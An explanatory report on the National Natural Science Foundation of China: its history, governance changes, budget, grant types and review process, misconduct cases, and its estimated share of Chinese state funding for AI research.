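# The National Natural Science Foundation of China: history, structure and role in AI funding

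## What is the NSFC, and who controls it?

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) is a state body that gives competitive grants for basic research, which seeks new knowledge without a particular product or use as its immediate aim. Scientists at universities and institutes apply, other scientists judge the applications, and the NSFC funds the projects it selects. It does no research itself, and its constitution, in the chapter on *Management Bodies*, rules out research units of its own. The money comes from the National Natural Science Fund, which draws mainly on the central budget. In 2025 the NSFC put 37.07 billion yuan (about $5.4 billion) into 58,800 projects, as Li Menghan (2026) reported in *NSFC supports nearly 59,000 science projects with over $5 billion in funding*. AI is one of many fields these projects cover.

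The NSFC interprets "basic" fairly broadly. Its current budget document, *国家自然科学基金委员会2026年度部门预算* (2026), gives its mission as basic research plus "applied basic research", meaning fundamental questions that arise directly or indirectly from a practical need.

The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) has managed the NSFC since 2018. Since 2023, MOST has answered to the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Communist Party body that directs national science policy. Neither body oversaw the NSFC when it was founded.

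### The letters of 1981 and the founding

On 15 May 1981, during a meeting of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, 89 of its members wrote to Deng Xiaoping and other leaders to ask for a science fund. They wanted the state to set money aside every year for basic and applied basic research anywhere in the country. Most accounts describe one letter, and Tang Aoqing's article on the grant system's contribution to basic research, *基金制促进我国基础研究发展*, credits the physicist Xie Xide with starting it. Shang Yusheng's chronicle of Chinese science funds, *中国科学基金大事记* (1992), records two letters, one with 48 signatures from the mathematics and physics division and one with 41 from biology.

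This would change who got research money, and why. Under the old system money largely went to institutions, whereas a grant goes to a named person whose proposal other specialists have judged good. According to Shang's chronicle, Song Jian, the state councillor in charge of science, later said that grants had helped to correct barriers between government departments, equal shares regardless of results, and low-grade duplication. Some units inside the Academy and the universities had divided their operating money by headcount. Shi Changxu, one of the new foundation's first deputy heads, wrote in his introduction to it, *中国国家自然科学基金委员会*, that research had also lost touch with both teaching and industry, and that many scientists lacked the money to do useful work.

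The leadership agreed quickly, and in March 1982 the Academy opened a small fund that took applications from the whole country, with 30 million yuan a year from the state until 1985. The idea became general policy in March 1985, when a Party decision called for a national foundation and said researchers should eventually get their project money mainly by applying for it. In January 1986 the State Council, China's cabinet, told institutes that mainly did basic research to expect only a fixed sum for running costs and to apply for grants to cover the rest.

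In the memoir *李政道先生与国家自然科学基金*, former NSFC head Chen Jia'er (2024) gives much of the credit to T. D. Lee, the Chinese-American Nobel laureate in physics, who collected material on foreign funding agencies and passed it to the Academy's leaders. According to Shang, Deng told Lee in July 1985 that everyone would favour a national foundation.

The State Council founded the NSFC on 14 February 1986 and named Tang Aoqing, a theoretical chemist, as its first head. It had a committee of 25 scientists and managers and 80 million yuan for its first year. Tang told the committee's first full meeting that the NSFC should rely on experts, act democratically, support the best and be fair, according to Shi Changxu's memorial tribute to him, *忆唐敖庆先生* (2008). The formula still appears in the 2026 budget document.

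### The move under the ministry in 2018

For its first 32 years, the NSFC was "a public institution directly under the State Council" (*General Provisions*, 2017). In March 2018, the Party's Central Committee (2018) issued a reform plan that put the NSFC under the management of the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST).

The line comes at the end of an item on rebuilding the ministry, which also absorbed the State Administration of Foreign Experts Affairs. The item gives reasons for the rebuilt ministry as a whole, such as a stronger national innovation system and better allocation of scientific resources, but none specific to the NSFC. The closest it comes to an explanation is in its list of the ministry's duties. MOST was to lead a single national platform for science programs, with a shared system for coordinating, evaluating and supervising project money. A large funder that reported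 directly to the cabinet presumably did not fit well with that plan.

The plan also does not mention rank. The NSFC is a vice-ministerial body, half a step below a ministry. A year later, its then head, Li Jinghai (2019), told the NSFC's full committee in *全面深化科学基金改革* that relations between the Party groups of the two bodies would follow the central rules for ministries and the national bureaus they manage, which is consistent with that rank. So the downgrading that Stephen Chen (2018) reported in *'Fear everywhere'*, in the *South China Morning Post*, was a loss of access to the cabinet, not of rank.

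Researchers still reacted badly. Chen took his headline from Yang Jinbo, a physics professor at Peking University, who was receiving messages from worried colleagues as they spoke. *Chinese leaders create science mega-ministry* (2018), a news report in *Nature*, described fears that funding for basic research would fall. The NSFC, however, says on its English website that it "kept its due independence in operation". Li said that MOST would handle "macro-management", coordination, supervision and evaluation, while the NSFC would operate "relatively independently" and keep charge of funding plans, program design, review, approval and project monitoring. He judged that a year's experience had proved the arrangement sound, but as head of the managed body he could be expected to say so at such a meeting.

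The fund's awards rose from about 30.7 billion yuan in 2018 to 37.07 billion in 2025, not adjusted for inflation, so the fear about money looks wrong, at least for the NSFC. The State Council's first Regulations on the fund (*国家自然科学基金条例*, 2007) had already made the science ministry responsible for macro-management and coordination of the fund's work eleven years before the reform.

There is better evidence of a shift in the NSFC's direction. In 2018 it drew up a reform program of 55 tasks. By Li's account, it finalized the program after instructions from Vice-Premier Liu He and requests from the science minister, Wang Zhigang. One task was to sort proposals by type of research question, with a separate class for work that meets a national need or overcomes a technical bottleneck. Li also promised to make major economic and social needs an important basis for allocating money. His Party group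 reported to the ministry's Party group twice that year.

Not all of this can be attributed to the ministry. Chinese science policy was turning toward national needs more broadly, and Li says the reform ideas grew out of wide consultation with scientists in China and abroad. The number of projects on topics that researchers choose themselves also did not fall immediately. In 2018 the NSFC funded 18,947 General Program grants, its main grants of that type, 811 more than in 2017. Li describes no case of MOST intervening in the decision on an individual grant, though his speech would be unlikely to mention one.

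### The Party commission and the two centres

The next reorganisation, in March 2023, mostly changed the bodies above the NSFC. Xiao Jie (2023), in *关于国务院机构改革方案的说明*, the official explanation to the National People's Congress, justified it by international competition in technology and "external containment and suppression", and said that the Party centre needed tighter, unified leadership of science. The reorganisation created the Central Science and Technology Commission, which reports to the Politburo and has jurisdiction over MOST, making it the highest authority in the field, according to Qian (2023) in *Governance Restructuring of China's Science and Technology System*. *Details of new central sci-tech commission revealed* lists several older leading groups that the commission replaced, including those for national laboratories and long-term science planning.

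*重新组建科学技术部* (2023), a text published by the People's Daily, moves MOST's work on farming technology, high-tech industry and foreign experts to other ministries. Outside readers disagreed about the result. The Georgetown research centre CSET, introducing its translation of the *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions*, described a weakened ministry, whereas the Asia Society's *Beijing's Tech Restructuring Signals Enhanced Competition With the United States* expected a leaner but more powerful one. The dispute matters less for the NSFC, because MOST kept its responsibilities for basic research and the plan states that it still manages the NSFC.

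The NSFC also grew when two of the ministry's centres, the Administrative Center for China's Agenda 21 and the High Technology Research and Development Center, moved to it. It thereby took on work on projects that the National Natural Science Fund does not pay for. The 2026 budget sets the NSFC and its centres a target of at least 500 final project evaluations under the National Key R&D Program and the national major science projects. The same document requires the fund's work to carry out the Commission's instructions, among others.

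### The revised Regulations

The State Council revised the fund's legal basis, the Regulations of 2007, through Order No. 796, dated 8 November 2024. The new text, *国家自然科学基金条例* (2024), took effect on 1 January 2025.

A new Article 2 places the fund's work under the "centralised and unified leadership" of the Party's Central Committee and directs it toward the frontiers of science, the economy, major national needs and public health. The 2007 text had no comparable provision. Under Article 5, the fund should now combine free exploration with goal-directed research. Other changes encourage local governments and companies to pay into joint programs, and require applicants to sign a pledge on research integrity and ethics. The pledge covers work that would endanger national security, the public interest or human health, and anyone who does such work is barred for life from applying.

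Article 6 is the most relevant to the NSFC's independence. It lists the NSFC's powers, from funding plans through to review and approval, in almost the same words that Li Jinghai used in 2019, so the division of labour agreed after 2018 is now law. But it omits his phrase about operating "relatively independently". MOST gains "supervision and inspection" in addition to the macro-management it already had.

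A smaller change affects people who study the NSFC from outside. When the NSFC made an award, the 2007 Regulations required it to publish the applicant's basic details, the host institution (the registered university or institute that submits the application and administers the grant), the project title and the planned amount. Under the new text, it only has to notify the applicant and the host in writing at that point. It must then publish the funded projects and how the money was disbursed at the end of the year.

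### The present organisation

The NSFC's headquarters has 16 units, by the 2026 budget document. Six of them do administrative work: the general office, the Party committee, and the bureaus for planning and policy, finance, international cooperation and personnel. Nine are science departments, which write the calls for proposals in their fields and organise the reviews:

- Mathematical and Physical Sciences
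- Chemical Sciences
- Life Sciences
- Earth Sciences
- Engineering and Materials Sciences
- Information Sciences
- Management Sciences
- Health Sciences
- Interdisciplinary Sciences

The last unit is a department for international research funding. AI belongs to Information Sciences, where it has its own application code, F06.

The NSFC launched its Health Sciences department in 2010, according to Wikipedia's *National Natural Science Foundation of China*, which is a weak source for the date. Li Jinghai counted eight science departments in March 2019, and the ninth, Interdisciplinary Sciences, followed in 2020. The NSFC also has five affiliated bodies outside headquarters. The two centres from MOST receive state subsidies, while the other three support themselves. Those three are a service centre for headquarters, a centre for science communication and the transfer of results, and a Sino-German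 centre for research exchange.

The State Council appoints the president and vice presidents under the *Leadership Structure* article of the NSFC's constitution (2017), which predates the move to MOST. The NSFC's *Organization* page lists Dou Xiankang as the current president, with six vice presidents. Each science department has a director-general, a working scientist from the field who serves a four-year term and at most two terms in a row. The director-general is responsible for the academic direction of the funding, while an executive deputy runs the department and must consult the director-general on major decisions.

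The NSFC itself approves grants. Under the *Funding Management* chapter of its constitution (2017), its council meeting gives final approval after the outside reviewers have reported. The Regulations of 2007 and 2024 both forbid the NSFC to reject the reviewers' opinion because it holds a different academic view, but they do not rule out rejection on other grounds.

Neither version of the Regulations gives MOST a part in choosing individual projects. MOST and the Commission exert their influence earlier, when the NSFC decides which subjects to favour. The Regulations require the NSFC to draw up its development plan and yearly guide for applicants in line with the national plans for the economy and for science. In April 2026 the science minister, Yin Hejun, told the NSFC's plenary session that it should strengthen the "strategic, forward-looking, and systematic layout of basic research", as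 Li Menghan reported. The same session approved a draft outline of the NSFC's plan for 2026–30.

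## How much money does the NSFC have, and how does it choose what to fund?

The plenary session of April 2026 also approved the NSFC's budget plan for the year. That budget contains three totals that are easy to confuse, and the largest is half as big again as the smallest:

- **62.94 billion yuan** is the NSFC's total budget. It includes 6.81 billion carried over from earlier years and 4.80 billion of other income, mostly from the outside partners who help to pay for joint funds.
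- **51.23 billion yuan** is the central government's appropriation to the NSFC for 2026.
- **41.86 billion yuan** (about $6.15 billion) is the part of that appropriation that goes to the National Natural Science Fund. It pays for the grants, and for the reviews and computer systems behind them.

The last figure is the best guide to the money for grants. It rose 6.09% on 2025, while the appropriation as a whole fell 14.89%. The NSFC attributes the fall to lower spending on major science and technology projects, which are large state projects outside the Fund. The budget tables have no separate line for these projects, but the science spending that isn't itemised gives a rough estimate of 14.1 billion yuan in 2025 and 3.5 billion in 2026. That drop of 10.6 billion is larger than the 9.0 billion fall in the whole appropriation, so the fall does not mean that China cut its support for NSFC grants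 by 15%.

The Fund's budget line for 2026 is more than 500 times its 1986 budget of 80 million yuan, without adjusting for inflation. CGTN's *China boosts 2026 science funding, focusing on basic research* (2026) gives a forty-year total of about 880,000 projects and 460.8 billion yuan. The NSFC awarded 37.07 billion yuan in 2025 alone, equal to about 8% of that sum.

The NSFC's *2025年度部门决算* (2026), its accounts for 2025, show 40.11 billion yuan of state money spent under the Fund's line. This spending differs from the awards total because an award is a promise of money for several years, whereas the accounts record what the NSFC paid out in one. The awards total also counts only the direct costs of General Program grants, meaning the costs of the research itself, and leaves out the overheads that go to the host institution.

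### The types of grant

The Fund pays for 18 types of grant, which differ mainly in who chooses the topic and what the grant is supposed to achieve.

In the General Program, the oldest and largest type, researchers choose their own topics. It received 31% of the award money in 2025. The NSFC also uses it to keep disciplines in balance, so it funds General Program projects in almost every field it recognises.

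Researchers also choose their own topics under the Young Scientists Fund, but its purpose is to build careers. Tier C, the entry tier, is especially meant to help young researchers learn to lead projects independently. Men must be under 35 to apply, and women have a separate age limit. In a survey for the 2025 accounts, 89.3% of tier C grant holders said it was the first national project they had led. Tiers B and A are for researchers with a stronger record, and replaced the Excellent Young Scientists Fund and the National Science Fund for Distinguished Young Scholars. Nobody can win the same tier twice, although holders of an A grant can apply for an extension. The NSFC renamed the entry tier in 2025 as part of an effort to stop people treating career grants as titles. In 2026 it began reviewing the youngest tier A applicants (men under 35 and women under 38) separately, and promised long-term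 support to those who succeed.

Two other grant types are for particular groups. Regional grants go to full-time staff at institutions in designated, mostly less developed areas, and since 2016 each researcher has been limited to three. The Excellent Young Scientists Fund (Overseas) pays researchers with posts abroad to move to China and is open to foreigners with no Chinese background.

For key projects, major projects, Major Research Plans and special programs, the NSFC sets the theme and researchers propose how to tackle it. A Major Research Plan runs for years, with repeated calls for proposals under one theme. A special program can be much narrower. In July, the NSFC (2026) opened one for studies to support its own advice on science strategy and took applications until 28 August, five months after the main deadline.

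Joint funds bring in outside money and outside priorities. In the NSFC's 2026 joint fund with companies, for example, one topic under the China National Petroleum Corporation is how to control the structure and properties of high-pressure polyolefins, a family of plastics. The projects are still supposed to be basic research, but they start from a company's problem. The NSFC also has grants for building new scientific instruments, including some of its largest awards.

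| Grant | Length | Typical size |
|---|---|---|
| General Program | 4 years | 494,000 yuan in direct costs (2025 average) |
| Young Scientists Fund C | 3 years | 300,000 yuan |
| Excellent Young Scientists Fund (Overseas) | 3 years | 1–3 million yuan |
| Company joint fund, key-support project | 4 years | 2.6 million yuan in direct costs |
| Company joint fund, integrated project | 4 years | 10 million yuan in direct costs |
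| Instrument grant, open application | 5 years | 8.9 million yuan (2016–25 average) |
| Instrument grant, nominated by a ministry or similar body | 5 years | 89 million yuan (2016–25 average) |

The grant sizes for joint funds and overseas researchers come from the 2026 calls. All three tiers of Young Scientists grants are lump sums, so applicants do not have to submit a budget. Most other grants require one.

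### From the January guide to the August decision

Most types of grant follow the same yearly cycle. The NSFC published its guide for 2026 on 19 January, according to 环球网's *推出7项改革!2026年度国家自然科学基金项目指南出炉* (2026), and took applications from 1 March until 4 p.m. on 20 March.

Applicants need a doctorate, a senior professional title, or recommendations from two senior people in their field. They normally apply through the institution that employs them. Under the NSFC's 2026 rules, a researcher with a senior title can hold or apply for at most two grants of the main types at once, including those led by someone else. Anyone who wins a General Program grant must skip a year before applying for another.

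Applicants also label their proposal as either "free exploration", which starts from curiosity, or "goal-oriented" research, which starts from an economic, social or national need. Li Jinghai introduced this sorting after 2018 with four classes, and the NSFC cut them to two in 2024. For the General Program, Young Scientists C and key projects, reviewers assess the two classes separately.

The NSFC then has 45 days to check eligibility and paperwork. In 2026 it received 470,561 applications and accepted 469,429 of them after this initial check and any appeals, so only about one in 400 failed.

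The real selection starts with written peer review. Under its General Program rules of March 2026, the NSFC draws at least three specialists at random from its pool of reviewers. They judge the proposal's scientific value, originality, social impact and feasibility, and consider the team's experience and the spending plan. Applicants can name up to three people they do not want as reviewers. The NSFC must consider the request but does not have to grant it.

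NSFC staff use the scores and comments to decide which proposals go on to a panel meeting. They can also put forward a proposal that seems unusually original, so the written reviews don't entirely decide which proposals advance. The panel sees the proposals, the reviews and the funding plan for the year, and votes by secret ballot. A proposal needs the votes of more than half of the experts present. The NSFC checks the applicants against a national database of research misconduct, and its council meeting approves the grants in August. Funded research starts the following January. Unsuccessful applicants receive the reasons and the reviewers' comments, and can ask for a re-examination.

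A system that requires a majority may well reject ideas that experts disagree about. The NSFC seems to recognize this, because in 2025 it began a pilot for "major non-consensus" projects, which it selects, funds and manages by different methods.

The Information Sciences department, whose fields include AI, received 21,284 General Program applications in 2025 and funded 2,476, or 11.6%. That was close to the average for the whole program. Mathematical and Physical Sciences funded 14.8% of its applications, and Health Sciences 8.9%. The average Information Sciences grant was almost exactly 500,000 yuan in direct costs, or about $73,000. Over four years that is 125,000 yuan a year, enough to support a small project but not a large laboratory or much computing.

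### The larger round of 2026

The NSFC announced the results of its 2026 round on 26 August, having approved 69,563 grants of ten types. Young Scientists C grants rose by 12,046 (50.1%) from 2025, to about 36,100, and General Program grants rose by 3,400 (14.8%), to about 26,400. Together, these two types made up about nine-tenths of all grants approved by that date.

Dividing the 69,563 approved grants by the 469,429 accepted applications gives 14.8%, which understates the success rate because the applications include types that the NSFC was still reviewing in August, such as some joint funds and instrument grants. For the same reason, 69,563 is not the total for the year. Yicai Global's *China’s Basic Research Funder to Back Nearly 70,000 Projects* (2026) reported a rise of about 31%, which only makes sense as a comparison with the same stage of the previous round. Compared with the full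 2025 total of 58,777 grants, the rise so far is 18%.

The NSFC did not give a success rate for the General Program in 2026, according to Yicai Global. The NSFC says that grants in both of the expanded types grew much faster than applications, so both success rates must have risen. If applications did not fall, the rate was between 11.6% and 13.3% for the General Program and between 14.4% and 21.6% for Young Scientists C. Young researchers' chances may therefore have improved substantially, while the General Program remained very competitive.

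It is less clear how the NSFC will pay for this. At 2025 grant sizes, the extra grants in these two types would commit about 5.3 billion yuan, more than twice the increase in the Fund's budget line. Payments can be spread over several years. The central government may also have added money after the March budget, since the NSFC credits its strong support and *China to boost youth science funding by over 50% in 2026* (Li Menghan, 2026) reported the expansion only in May. The grants may also be smaller. Evaluators of the 2025 grants had suggested cutting the size of Young Scientists C grants if the budget could not grow fast enough.

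### Falling rates and uneven access

Those evaluators worked for an outside organisation that the NSFC commissioned, and the NSFC published their findings with its 2025 accounts. The evaluators gave the General Program 94.68 points out of 100 and Young Scientists C 95.37. Despite these high scores, the same reports contain fairly blunt criticisms.

The main problem is that too few applicants succeed. The success rate for Young Scientists C fell from 17.0% in 2023 to 15.5% in 2024 and 14.4% in 2025, the lowest in its history, even though the number of grants rose. The General Program's rate had stopped falling but was also at a historic low. Within Young Scientists C, Information Sciences had the steepest relative fall of any department, from 23.1% to 17.5% in two years. The evaluators warned that young researchers were spending too much time polishing proposals, and that low success rates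 could discourage them from doing basic research at all.

The evaluators partly blame host institutions. Some set application targets for their staff, or reward and punish them based on whether they apply, which draws in teachers and medical staff with little chance of success. In its 2026 rules, the NSFC tells hosts to avoid such "mass mobilisation". But the NSFC presumably added to the pressure itself in 2024, when it dropped a rule that made General Program applicants sit out a year after two failures in a row. The evaluators now want a similar rule, a one-year suspension for applicants whose proposals score badly. They also suggest that departments screen out weak proposals before review, and that the NSFC call in institutions that submit many applications and win few grants.

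The NSFC's grant holders do not spend all the money they receive, although more would help. General Program projects that finished in 2025 had used 76% of their budgets on average. Hosts keep the remainder and are supposed to use it for basic research. In the evaluators' survey, 54% of hosts either did nothing to pool leftover money or returned it to the same team under another name. The finance ministry's budget review centre found a similar problem when it evaluated the instrument grants, which it gave a lower score of 86.52. Of 392 finished projects, 155 had at least a fifth of their money left. Some applicants had inflated their budgets to reach the 10 million yuan ceiling.

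The NSFC also admits that its career grants are concentrated in favoured regions and institutions. Beijing, Jiangsu, Guangdong, Shanghai and Zhejiang won 49% of the Young Scientists C grants in 2025. Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Qinghai and Tibet together won 264, about 1%. The first group has far more universities and researchers, so the gap alone doesn't show that reviewing is biased. But the evaluators report that universities in the state's "Double First-Class" program for elite institutions generally have higher success rates than other hosts. Even if their proposals are better, the concentration reinforces itself, because weaker regions struggle to keep the young scientists who might improve them.

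The NSFC runs a permanent regional grant program to address this. In 2026, 11 poorer or more remote regions put topics into a joint fund. For those topics, the NSFC also encourages local scientists to apply and requires outside applicants to team up with an institution or company in the region. The evaluators suggest going further, with youth grants co-financed by local governments and a higher age limit in weaker regions.

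The evaluators also doubted the precision of the reviews. Most Young Scientists C proposals have only three written reviewers, so one eccentric opinion can decide the outcome. Some panels also judge General Program, Young Scientists and regional proposals together in the same session. They suggested using five reviewers instead of three, which would add greatly to the reviewing workload. With three reviewers each, the General Program and Young Scientists C applications of 2025 already required about 1.1 million reviews.

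### Plagiarism, ghostwriting and lobbying

Some applicants plagiarise their applications or buy them. The NSFC's *国家自然科学基金委有关科研失信案件通报（2026年第1批）* (2026), a notice of 20 sets of cases, names 15 people penalised over plagiarised applications, none of which had won a grant. Most received a three-year ban from applying, and two who tried to hide the copying received four years. Ghostwriting is harder to detect. One researcher in Beijing bought an application from a company in 2021 and won a grant with it. The NSFC later cancelled the grant, recovered the money and banned the researcher for five years, but the ban began only in May 2025.

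Generative AI makes ghostwriting cheaper, and the 2026 rules forbid applications generated directly by AI. Applicants can still use AI to follow the literature and collect references if they check the output and declare that they used AI.

Lobbying is a more serious threat to the system, because the process depends on reviewers' independence. The Chinese term is *da zhaohu* (打招呼), roughly "putting in a word", and it means finding out who may review a proposal and asking them to favour it. The notice describes four people who approached potential reviewers, three of them on behalf of other applicants. One did so during the review rounds of 2021 to 2024, so random selection of reviewers had not stopped the practice. Their bans ranged from three to seven years, and the longest went to a man who also obstructed the investigation. The NSFC also permanently barred one reviewer from reviewing or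 applying, for breaking its rules on conduct and confidentiality between 2022 and 2024.

The NSFC calls lobbying a "chronic disease" and has run a special campaign against it. In the 2026 guide, it promises to turn the measures that worked into permanent rules. Twenty sets of punished cases cannot show how common lobbying is, or whether the campaign has reduced it. In the evaluators' survey, Young Scientists C applicants rated the fairness of the reviews at 3.85, apparently on a five-point scale. The evaluators called this fairly high, although a 4 on their satisfaction scale means only "fairly satisfied".

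## How much of China's state funding for AI research passes through the NSFC?

Probably less than a tenth of China's state funding for AI research passes through the NSFC, and perhaps only 2–3%. Both figures are rough calculations for 2018, based on estimates by American researchers. The NSFC is a major funder of basic research, but the Chinese state spends far more on applied research and development, and most of that money goes through other programs.

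### The main channels

In 2014 the State Council reorganised most centrally funded research programs. It merged hundreds of overlapping or underperforming ones into five categories, according to Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*, a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), an American non-profit that runs federally funded research centres. The five are:

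- the NSFC, for basic research
- the National Key R&D Program, in which universities, institutes and companies work on practical economic and social problems
- the National Science and Technology Major Projects, for a small number of strategically important industries and technologies
- guidance funds, which are essentially state-backed venture capital
- the Bases and Talents program, for laboratories and research teams

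This leaves out a lot of state research money. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, universities and national laboratories have their own budgets, which pay for staff and facilities. The military's separate research budget is secret. China's Ministry of Finance, in its budget report *关于2025年中央和地方预算执行情况与2026年中央和地方预算草案的报告* (2026), describes the policy for basic research as a mix of "competitive" and "stable" support. NSFC grants are competitive.

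Local governments spend more on science and technology than the central government does. All levels of government spent 1,206.2 billion yuan in 2025, according to Liu Yin's *2025年科学技术支出12062亿元*. The central government spent 387.7 billion of this directly, and local governments spent the other two-thirds or so, although central transfers may have paid for part of their share.

The National Natural Science Fund spent 40.11 billion yuan of state money in the same year. It looks very different depending on the total beside it:

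| Total for 2025 | Billion yuan | The Fund's spending as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All R&D in China, public and private | 3,920 | 1.0% |
| Science spending by all levels of government | 1,206 | 3.3% |
| Science spending by the central government | 388 | 10.3% |
| Basic research, from all sources | nearly 280 | about 14% |

The science minister, Yin Hejun, gave the R&D and basic research totals in Xinhua's *China hits record R&D spending, unveils innovation push through 2030* (2026). Total R&D spending was 2.8% of GDP. It had grown from 3.63 trillion yuan in 2024, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Communiqué on National Expenditures on Science and Technology in 2024* (2025). Basic research made up 7.08% of total R&D spending, passing 7% for the first time.

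The 3.3% figure probably understates the NSFC's share of state R&D funding, because government science spending also covers things like administration and popular science. The 14% figure is more informative for the NSFC, though some of its grants fund the "applied basic research" in its mission.

The NSFC's budget is growing more slowly than central government spending on science. For 2026, the Ministry of Finance planned to increase central science spending by 10%, to 426.4 billion yuan, and central spending on basic research by 16.3%. The NSFC's budget rose by only 6.1%. Basic research funding for other recipients must therefore be growing faster overall than the NSFC's, and the ministry promises support for national laboratories, key laboratories and leading universities.

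### Money that the NSFC handles for other programs

The two centres that the NSFC took over from MOST help to manage the National Key R&D Program. In its 2025 accounts, the NSFC records 13 million yuan for the centres' administrative costs, such as offices, heating and power. This doesn't include the research projects, which cost far more.

In November 2026, the NSFC issued application guides for five "key special programs", according to Sina's *基金委发布5个重点专项2026年度项目申报指南* (2026). The National Key R&D Program uses this name for its themed parts, so the NSFC probably now runs some of that program's calls too. Sina does not name the five programs, and it is unclear whether any concern AI.

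A larger uncertainty is how much of the NSFC's unitemised science spending went to AI. This spending came to roughly 14 billion yuan in 2025, about a third of the Fund's total, and probably went to major projects. If even a modest share went to AI, the NSFC would handle considerably more AI money than its grants suggest.

### The New Generation AI Major Project

The state also has a Major Project specifically for AI. The project's own office, not the NSFC, issued the official notice for its first public call of 2026, which opened in June (*新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项第一批公开项目申报指南发布*, 2026).

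Scientists who apply to the NSFC's General Program propose a question, while teams that apply to the Major Project pick a direction from the office's guide and have to cover every performance target attached to it. Experts who helped write the guide or the plans behind it can't apply. Applicants have to log in to see the full guide, according to NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on "Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence"* (2026). This makes it hard for outsiders to compare the guide's topics with the NSFC's.

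The Major Project is designed for large teams. Companies, universities and research institutes can all lead bids, and a project can normally have up to five sub-projects and ten institutions. Its leader must have a doctorate or a senior professional title, have been born in 1966 or later, and spend at least six months a year on the work. Every bid also needs a recommendation from an approved body, such as a central ministry's science department, a provincial science department or certain industry associations. The team leader then defends the proposal before a panel of experts. After the award, the office evaluates the project at key points to decide how to support it further. Ordinary NSFC applicants don't need a ministry's backing, and their proposals are mostly reviewed in writing.

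The notice contains no award sizes. Shanghai's 2025 figures give some idea of the difference in scale, although they cover all fields of science. According to the Shanghai science commission's *数看上海科技*, institutions in the city won 5,484 NSFC grants worth 3.91 billion yuan, or about 710,000 yuan each. They also led 81 new Major Projects with 2.16 billion yuan from the central budget, an average of 26.7 million. Their 120 new projects under the National Key R&D Program averaged 6.9 million. The average Major Project received about 37 times as much as the average NSFC grant, though several institutions may have shared the money.

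Shanghai nevertheless received more from the NSFC than from the other two programs combined, which shows that small grants can add up. This pattern may not hold elsewhere, because Shanghai has many strong universities and the figures for the other two programs include only projects that its institutions lead. The city's own science budget was much larger than any of these amounts, at 67.05 billion yuan, although not all of it pays for research.

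The state normally limits leaders of Major Projects and their sub-projects to two awards in total across these projects and the NSFC's biggest grants, which are its own major projects, its Basic Science Centers and instrument grants nominated by ministries. The limit does not cover the General Program, so a professor who leads part of the AI Major Project can also study a related question with an ordinary NSFC grant.

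### Counting AI grants at the NSFC

The NSFC's accounts have no line for AI, so researchers have to work out the total from individual grants, identified by application code or keyword. Its US counterpart, the National Science Foundation (NSF), discusses its AI investments in a separate section of its 2026 budget request.

NSFC staff and researchers on loan to its Information Sciences department review the applications and awards under F06, the AI code, every year, most recently in Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Acceptance and Funding Status of Artificial Intelligence Discipline Projects*, which covers 2024. Much the same group looked at the longer trend in the *Chinese Journal of Computers* in November 2025. They found that applications in 2024 were 2.06 times those of 2018, grants 1.46 times and money 1.55 times. (The English abstract has "times higher", but presumably means "times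 as many".)

Demand for AI grants has therefore grown much faster than supply. The ratios imply that an applicant's chance of success fell by about 29% over the six years, while the average grant grew by 6% before adjusting for inflation.

F06 covers only one discipline, and a lot of AI work belongs to others. For example, the Beijing Municipal Government's science fund uses codes of the same form, and its project guide lists research on how robots learn dexterous assembly under F03, a project with knowledge graphs under F02, and the use of reinforcement learning to design large-span buildings under E08. For one topic in the 2025 guide, an AI study companion that recognises emotions, applicants could choose between F06 and F02.

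In one similar case at the NSFC, a mathematics fund joined Shenzhen in 2024 in funding work on large AI models that guide surgical robots, under the *2024年度国家自然科学基金数学天元基金-深圳“数学与智能+”交叉重点专项申请指南*. The researchers were to find mathematical methods that cut a model's memory use by at least 30%. This is quite clearly AI research, but a count of the AI discipline's grants would probably miss it.

A keyword search would find it, but also the building project, which is mainly structural engineering. The right method depends on whether "AI research" means research on AI or any research that uses it. The gap between these two definitions will presumably widen as AI spreads through the sciences.

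Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, applied both methods to the NSFC's grants for 2018. By the NSFC's classification, AI received 139 million yuan from the General Program, or 1.2% of the program's funding. Including automation raised the share to 3.2%. They then searched the titles and abstracts of NSFC grants of all types for AI keywords and found 1,268 grants worth $118 million, or 3.1% of the total.

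If AI funding in the General Program had grown as fast as AI funding across the NSFC, it would have reached about 215 million yuan in 2024, or 2% of the program. This figure is a projection, but the actual share has a firm upper limit. The whole Information Sciences department, in which F06 is only one code, received 1.24 billion yuan from the General Program in 2025, or 10.9% of the program.

### Two estimates of the national total

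Acharya and Arnold, who worked at CSET, estimated how much the Chinese state as a whole spent on AI R&D in 2018. They took the finance ministry's total for each kind of research and multiplied it by the AI share of a program they considered typical. For all basic research, they used the NSFC, with an AI share of 1–3%. For applied research and development, they used the National Key R&D Program and checked the descriptions of 594 planned sub-projects. Of these, 22 explicitly mentioned AI, intelligent systems or AI methods, and 85 qualified if robotics and anything "smart" also counted. The calls gave no budgets for sub-projects, so they assumed that all those within a program received equal amounts, and estimated that 3–10% of the money went to AI.

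This gave them an estimate of 11.7–39 billion yuan ($1.7–5.7 billion) for civilian spending. Their estimate for military spending, at most about 19 billion yuan, was little more than a guess. They concluded, with low to moderate confidence, that China's public spending on AI R&D was a few billion dollars. They were more confident that it was not the tens of billions some people had suggested.

The NSFC awarded about 30.7 billion yuan in 2018. If 1–3% of that went to AI, the NSFC provided 0.3–0.9 billion yuan, or 2–3% of the civilian total. Pairing the low NSFC figure with the high total, or the reverse, widens the range to 1–8%. Acharya and Arnold warned readers not to cite their intermediate figures on their own, because they calculated them only to find the order of magnitude, and the same warning applies to this share.

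Colvin and his colleagues at IDA used a stricter definition. They followed the US government's accounting, which doesn't count a project as AI if it belongs mainly to another category, such as robotics or large-scale data analysis. They found $32 million of AI research at the NSFC in 2018, or 1.0% of the $3.25 billion they examined. This fits the lower of the CSET figures. But for the National Key R&D Program they found only 0.7%, far below CSET's 3–10%.

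That disagreement greatly affects the estimate of the NSFC's share. If AI was only 0.7% of all applied research and development, and 1% of basic research, the civilian total falls to about 3.3 billion yuan and the NSFC's share rises to around 9%. Colvin and colleagues would not endorse this calculation, because they thought the programs they studied were a poor guide to the rest. Together, the NSFC and the National Key R&D Program made up only about 10% of the $60 billion that China's central and local governments spent on non-defence R&D in 2018.

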